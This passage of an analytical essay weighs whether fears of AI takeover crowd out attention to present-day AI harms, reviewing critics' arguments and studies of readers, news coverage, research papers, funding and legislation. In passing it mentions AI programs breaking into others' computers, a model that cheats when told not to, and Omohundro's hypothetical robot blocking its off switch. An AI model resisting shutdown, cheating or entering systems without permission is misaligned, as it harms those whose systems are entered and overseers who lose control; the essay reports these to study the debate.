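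On 1 October she turned to the voluntary standards that Trump and the heads of the main AI companies had signed two days earlier. Goodman (2026) quotes her in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* as saying that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing while lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

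The standards are good evidence for part of her case, since an agreement that no court can enforce places little burden on its signatories. But the same alarm led to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop the companies from building what they are trying to build, so the alarm is not purely a gain for them. The marketing explanation also fits Coxon poorly, because NDTV reported that he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested.

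Her remedy suits the summer's incidents well. If a company's program enters somebody else's computers, the victim can sue the company for damages, and the court does not have to decide whether the program was brilliant or badly made. Liability would do less against the extinction that Hubinger fears, since nobody would be left to sue afterward, but it could still make companies more careful beforehand.

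By early December Gebru was also criticising the focus on national security. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises a CNN interview in which she said that discussing AI mainly in terms of rival countries and hypothetical machines left discrimination, secretive decisions and the power of a few companies in the background. When officials treat a technology as a matter of national security, they can also take decisions about it out of public debate. Britain's narrowing of its institute is a better example of national security drawing attention away from present-day harms than of fear of takeover doing so.

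### Ball on who counts as an expert

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball criticised press coverage of the warnings. He thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had drawn so much attention when Bostrom and others had been saying the same thing for years. The press, in his view, had hardly examined where the claims came from. He thought reporters assumed that people who make a technology must know best what it will do, and treated everyone else as a sceptic to quote for balance. He cited Emily Bender, who asked how the news decides who is an expert on AI and wanted many other kinds of expertise to count.

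Training language models gives a person no special knowledge of how parliaments, armies or labour markets will react to them. But employees do know things that outsiders do not, such as how unreleased systems behave in tests, and the public learned about the break-ins largely because companies reported them. It is reasonable to trust Coxon more on what his colleagues believed than on whether they were right.

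Ball also criticized the concept of AGI behind the warnings. He observed that definitions of AGI leave out empathy and emotional intelligence and keep whatever tasks a company can measure and sell. He called the result scientifically meaningless as a description of human intelligence, and noted that few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that current AI is aware. These criticisms may all be true without making a takeover less likely. Omohundro's chess robot needs no feelings to block its off switch, and a machine that could plan, write software and run a business would be formidable even if it lacked empathy.

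His conclusion is close to the familiar argument that warnings of machine takeover distract from present-day harms. He quotes Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would make governments give up on governing existing technology.

### Mollick and the missing conversation about work

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts more of the warnings than Gebru or Ball does. In an interview with Mills for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026), he said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse". But he complained that people would be unable to talk about anything else, although he could name a thousand other problems already on their way.

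Mollick put work first on his list. He wants policies that encourage *augmentation*, in which AI helps people do their jobs, over *automation*, in which it replaces them. A hospital whose nurses use a program to draft their notes could let them spend the saved time with patients, or it could employ fewer nurses. The software may be the same in both cases. Mollick argues that people can still choose between these uses, and that they are more likely to choose well if somebody is discussing the choice. He made a similar point about schools, which AI is damaging, though it might also give every pupil a tutor.

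He already takes extinction seriously, so arguing that the danger is real doesn't answer him. His argument requires only that attention is scarce and badly divided, a claim he supported with an impression but no figures. His own interview is slight evidence against the strong version of this claim, that people can discuss nothing but doom. Although Axios put doom in the headline, it printed his views on jobs, schools and hospitals at length.

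### Human misuse and the conflict over values

The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal reached a similar conclusion after careers spent disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They thought the debate about AI safety was repeating the environmentalists' mistake by focusing on extinction and neglecting smaller, more plausible disasters. They cited a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war, because the world has too few usable warheads, but accepted that hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Extinction is the wrong test of whether AI is safe, because it excludes a war on that scale. The writers wanted more attention to the governments, criminals and armies that could use AI as a weapon.

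They also called the idea of *misalignment*, in which a model's behaviour departs from what people want, incoherent. Researchers apply the word both to a model that helps make a weapon when asked and to a model that cheats when told not to. These are different failures that need different remedies, since the first model should have refused and the second should have obeyed, but testers can observe and count both. Wiener's advice to make sure of a machine's purpose before starting it applies to both.

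Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, and that research on present accountability and on future safety could in theory inform each other. But they think this fails once people rank risks by expected value over all future generations, because a violation of someone's rights today can then never matter as much as a slight reduction in the chance of extinction. They prefer an approach in which no sum of benefits elsewhere can outweigh a basic right.

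They also argue that such calculations tend to miss an indirect risk. Violations of rights could weaken a democracy, the weakened democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and that failure could leave everyone unprepared for a real catastrophe. They admit that the claim needs research. If it is right, even a longtermist has a reason to care about a biased benefits system. But their objection applies only to longtermists, and some people who fear takeover are not longtermists.

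### Wang's warning and a disputed proof

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". He argued that AI had nearly mastered programming and become very capable in computer security, and that models still lacked practical knowledge and equipment but not intelligence. He expected them to automate AI research soon, and doubted that people could keep control if machines improved themselves without limit. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes his objection to "lazy" thinking in the industry, meaning the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. Three years earlier Nick Clegg, then also at Meta, had wanted such predictions to get less attention.

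Wang based part of his case on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open for more than 160 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just said he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) presented the problem as solved and reported Wang's view that AI research was much less demanding than proving the hypothesis. He reasoned that if AI could prove it, AI could soon do AI research too.

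Common Dreams noted that nobody had verified the claim. Outlook India described the hypothesis as still unsolved and credited an unreleased version of Claude with improving a related result from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Two mathematicians had examined that improvement, which is a real advance but not what Wang was praising. The episode supports Gebru's complaint that people draw conclusions from announcements about mathematics before mathematicians have checked them. Even a correct proof would leave a gap in the argument, one also present in Good's account of an intelligence explosion. A mathematician can check a finished proof at a desk, but AI researchers must also run long and expensive experiments.

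Some people who agreed with Wang about the danger still criticized him. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an agreement with China. He also said that public debate should stop "taking its cues from the AI industry", a position consistent with the views of both Ball and Gebru. In a second post, Wang defended Meta's record, saying the company had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months over safety.

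Other critics, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, denied that superintelligence was coming at all. She wrote that the danger lay in the people who control the technology. Sanders, by contrast, called for a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres in the same statement. People living beside data centres and people who feared extinction could both support him for different reasons, as Stix and Maas had hoped.

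### Fewer examples of bias

The critics' examples of present-day harm had changed since 2016, when Crawford wrote about sentencing software and mislabelled photographs of Black people. Ball's 2026 list includes low-quality machine-made content, stolen intellectual property, the energy use of data centres, poorly treated data workers and lost jobs, as well as disinformation and help with biological weapons. Mollick named jobs, schools and health. In a June interview with Salon, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow described "reverse centaurs", his term for workers whom a machine directs rather than assists, as when an algorithm sets a driver's pace and pay. The interview also covered war. Of these critics, only Gebru put discrimination near the centre of her case.

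A few prominent articles cannot show how the whole debate shifted, but several causes would push it in this direction. Chatbots and layoffs affect far more people than sentencing software does. Recent tests have also found less racial bias in the largest language models. In the United States, any organisation that relies on federal money now has reasons to avoid the subject.

The change makes the two concerns harder to tell apart. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety organisation, cited attacks on infrastructure, bioterrorism and loss of control together in support of a global pause. The first two are also among the dangers that Ball and the Breakthrough Journal writers wanted people to discuss instead of extinction. The change also leaves bias competing for attention with other present-day harms, which the distraction argument does not account for. For example, a newspaper that replaces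 a story about a discriminatory hiring program with one about redundancies moves attention from one present-day harm to another.

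## How attention, research and money have been divided

For most of this history, the two sides had little more to argue from than a few articles by well-known critics, which are a poor guide to where a whole society's attention goes. Since 2016, researchers have counted newspaper stories, run experiments on readers and mapped who writes papers with whom. Most of this work measures how much attention each concern gets. It is harder to find out whether one concern grew at the other's expense, because that depends on what people would have cared about otherwise. Experiments come closest to answering that question, because the researcher decides which participants hear about extinction.

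### Three experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

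Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and significance, because an outcome might get a high score for either. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

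Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both February and June. If the distraction argument holds for readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of present-day harms. Those ratings changed as follows:

| Rating of present-day harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
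| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many comparisons a few large differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, only the February rise was clearly distinguishable from chance. That rise counts against the distraction argument, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of present-day harm.

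The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 among those participants is very unlikely. But all the June participants were American, while half the May participants were British, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

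In June, participants rated present-day harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equally significant if they happened. That is odd if they had the end of humanity in mind, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is too coarse to capture such a large difference.

The paper's title is stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the title's claim in their introduction and discussion, but at the end of their results they say only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

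Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following the news for several years. And a participant can give bias a 9 and extinction an 8 without having to choose between them, whereas an editor has only one front page and the chair of a parliamentary committee might have time for only ten hearings a year. If the chair moves four of those hearings from hiring software to loss of control, hiring software gets less attention, even though the chair is as worried about it as before.

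*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but not in institutions that set agendas, award funding or regulate. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms, a claim that experiments on the public cannot test.

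### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so nobody could give every message a high score.

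Of the six themes tested, jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall and did badly in nearly every group, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. No theme covered discrimination or faulty data. The closest was inequality, which also did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that Americans find existential risk uniquely gripping, but it also gives no reason to think that biased software would grip them if talk of existential risk stopped.

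Three messages are a small sample of what could be written about a theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the mental health score. The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still worry people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. They did not test whether hearing one message reduces concern about another.

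They take extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect this to win public support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. If other campaigners follow the advice, people who fear a takeover will spend part of their budgets publicising present-day harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. This would do little to draw attention to discrimination, though.

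Both concerns may be losing more attention to subjects outside AI than to each other. In June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides by young people who had confided in chatbots. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than just before them, but ChatGPT was then increasing interest in almost everything to do with AI.

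### What newspapers covered

The AAAI panel that Eric Horvitz co-chaired complained in 2009 that the public dwelt on radical outcomes, but it gave no counts. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, judged how optimistic it was and marked any hopes or concerns from a fixed list that it expressed.

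The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, but it started from almost nothing. The workers marked this fear only 231 times in thirty years, in fewer than 3 per cent of the paragraphs. That count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a concern if even one of the three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one mark in five was wrong. Throughout the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, so a reader of the Times was much more likely to read enthusiasm about AI than either kind of worry.

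Fast and Horvitz's list of concerns included lost jobs, military uses and machines that lack ethics, but not biased decisions, privacy or bad data. They based the list partly on the AAAI panel's report, which did not list discrimination or faulty data. Their study shows that fear of losing control grew, but it can't show whether stories about credit files or face recognition grew faster.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted news coverage of both concerns during a period that includes the extinction statements. The researchers collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every harm an article mentioned and sort the summaries by type. They found harms in 16,312 articles, each of which could count under several types.

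| Subject | Share of articles that mention a harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

About 2,100 articles mentioned discrimination and about 1,200 mentioned existential risk. The share of articles mentioning existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa. It was 9.1 per cent in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent in left-leaning ones.

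GPT-4o was not very good at sorting the summaries. Its agreement with human readers was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it put about 15 per cent of the test summaries in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate could have changed the order of privacy and discrimination. They are less likely to have reversed the nearly two-to-one gap between discrimination and existential risk, but they could have made it look larger or smaller. The sample also excludes most articles behind paywalls.

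The figures combine almost three years, so they can obscure short periods, such as a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction may well have led the news. A passing mention on an inside page counts the same as a front-page story, and the figures end almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. For the period they cover, though, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that doom dominated the news about AI's dangers.

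The same researchers used a different classification in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covered six countries over the same period. GPT-4o scored much higher here, at 0.90, partly because there were only seven broad categories. In the United States, 20.2 per cent of the articles mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0 per cent failures and limitations of AI systems.

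Neither category matches the two concerns well, so these similar figures do not show that the concerns received equal coverage. The system failure category includes stories about chatbots whose safeguards break easily as well as stories about the end of humanity. The discrimination category includes left-leaning outlets' reports of mortgage programs that turned down applicants of colour and right-leaning outlets' complaints that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Right-leaning outlets had the largest share of articles in this category, 36.1 per cent. An increase in stories about "bias" may therefore have little to do with the harms that Crawford wrote about in 2016.

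Allaham and colleagues also compared the news from the six countries with the documents behind the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 56 classifications of AI risk, most of them by researchers. They concluded that the press emphasizes tangible harm to society more than researchers do, and technical failures less. Misinformation, for instance, ranked last of the seven categories in the documents but was more prominent in the news. If they are right, journalists focused less on speculative dangers than their critics suppose.

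The comparison is loose because people who draw up classifications try to list every risk, whereas reporters usually write about one or two. It is therefore unsurprising that 71 per cent of the documents mention malicious use of AI, but only about a third of the news articles do. Only the rankings are comparable, and the 56 classifications are not a sample of what researchers spend their time on.

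In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They identified three main debates: how people build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Someone could want to slow down out of fear of takeover or anger at biased software, so a count by debate would divide the subject quite differently from a count by harm.

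### What researchers published

Roytburg and Miller measured the two research communities by their output. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Keywords alone let through many unrelated papers, so they had a language model read each title and abstract and discard those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, which they sorted by keywords:

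| | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety keywords only | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Ethics keywords only | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Ethics was slightly ahead of safety at these conferences, but the balance depends on which conferences Roytburg and Miller chose. FAccT and a conference on AI, ethics and society supplied 1,349 of the papers. If most of those were ethics papers, safety was well ahead at the general conferences on machine learning and language. Roytburg and Miller also left out law journals, where much work on discrimination appears, and the online forums where AI safety researchers publish.

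Together the two subjects made up about 6 per cent of papers at the twelve conferences. Someone who wants more research on bias would find far more potential recruits among the researchers who wrote the other 94 per cent than among AI safety researchers.

The figure for safety is also a poor measure of concern about takeover. Its keywords include "loss of control" and "power-seeking", but also "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "distributional shift". Distributional shift covers many present-day harms, such as a program that reads scans well in one hospital and badly in another. The instructions to the language model gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research, though the harm might be a present-day one, such as racist content. The ethics list is also broad, and includes copyright, deepfakes and job automation. These totals don't show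 how many papers were about takeover, but the number must be well below 2,874.

In their best-known result, Roytburg and Miller linked researchers who had written a paper together and found that 83.1 per cent of the links stayed within one community, either safety or ethics. The figure would be about 50 per cent if researchers chose co-authors without regard to subject. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent.

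These three percentages are consistent if, out of every 1,000 links, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. That leaves no links for researchers who publish on both subjects, yet 2,328 of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection (51 per cent) had done so. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left these people out of the calculation or to have assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the communities look more separate than they are.

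Part of the separation also comes from the method, because authors are labelled by their papers and co-authors share papers. Two people who have written only two safety papers, both together, will both count as safety researchers, and their link will count as one within the community. Colleagues in any speciality mostly write about that speciality, so it would help to have the same figure for, say, vision and language researchers.

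The evidence that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities is weaker than it first appears. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 per cent of researchers were on 88.1 per cent of these chains, but the figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, because well-connected people are on most of the chains in any network. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, against 21.5 per cent with random labels, so the two groups were further apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics could do the same, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

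The two communities mostly work apart, though the headline figure overstates how separate they are. This separation doesn't show that either takes resources from the other. Geologists and botanists also rarely write papers together, and that isn't treated as evidence that geology takes resources from botany.

### What donors, companies and governments spent

No reliable figure seems to exist for total spending on either concern. The available figures cover only scattered grants and pledges. The two main organisations working on takeover spent $1.75 million in 2014, while ten foundations pledged at least $200 million in 2023, mostly for work on present-day harms. These sums can't be compared directly, because they cover different numbers of years and some are pledges rather than spending.

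A few organisations received repeated grants from the same foundation, which makes it possible to compare what they got before and after the extinction statements:

| Donor and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Ford Foundation to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |
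| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years |

All three organisations work on present-day harms, and their annual funding rose in 2023. Funding for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000. The two Ford grants came in August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

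This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not much more. A foundation can take many months to approve a grant, so these grants may have been under way before the warnings. The three recipients are also not a representative sample of the field, and those that lost funding are less likely to appear in such a list. The increases may have been a reaction to the warnings, if the foundations wanted to strengthen the other side of the argument.

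Company spending is harder still to divide. A company might spend $10 million training a chatbot to refuse certain requests, and the same training might stop it from explaining how to make a weapon and from insulting people because of their religion. Any split of that money between the two concerns would be arbitrary. The budget of a government institute that tests models for hacking, weapons and loss of control is also hard to divide, because only part of it relates to takeover.

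Even complete financial accounts would not show that funding for work on superintelligence took money from work on present-day harms. That would also require some evidence of what donors would otherwise have funded. If Baum was right about how people came to work on superintelligence, much of the money would otherwise have gone to work on nuclear war or climate change, not to research on biased hiring.

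### What legislators took up

No one seems to have counted laws or parliamentary debates separately for the two concerns. Anyone who did would have to decide how to classify bills that serve both, such as a requirement to test systems before release, and whether a law about a few large companies should count as much as one about every employer.

The limited evidence suggests that work on present-day harms was active during the peak of the warnings. Between June and November 2023, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced bills on subjects including workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, though introducing a bill takes little effort and most never become law. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global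 Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee's statement suggests that some legislators were wary of such distraction, but it is not evidence that the distraction had happened.

Roytburg and Miller think the split between researchers has spread to policy. They complain that international reports on AI safety focus on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics cover fairness and ignore catastrophe. The claim about neglecting bias is exaggerated, since the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 has a section on bias as well as one on loss of control. These documents also have different purposes and are weak evidence about legislation.

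Public opinion may have little influence on AI policy anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues cite political research suggesting that when voters do not rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens. If that is true of AI, a finding that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once is little help in predicting which bills get a vote.

The table sets out how the evidence bears on the claim that concern about takeover has displaced concern about present-day harms.

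| Arena | Best evidence | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments | Against displacement in individual readers | Moderate for short-term effects, low for long-term ones |
| News coverage | The 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues | Against dominance by takeover from 2022 to 2024; no test of displacement | Moderate on the balance, low on displacement |
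| Researchers | Roytburg and Miller's count of conference papers | Rough parity between broad safety and ethics; no test of displacement | Moderate on parity at these conferences, low elsewhere |
| Money | Repeated grants to three organisations, and scattered pledges | Slightly against displacement | Low |
| Lawmaking | Bills introduced in 2023, without a systematic count | Unclear | Very low |
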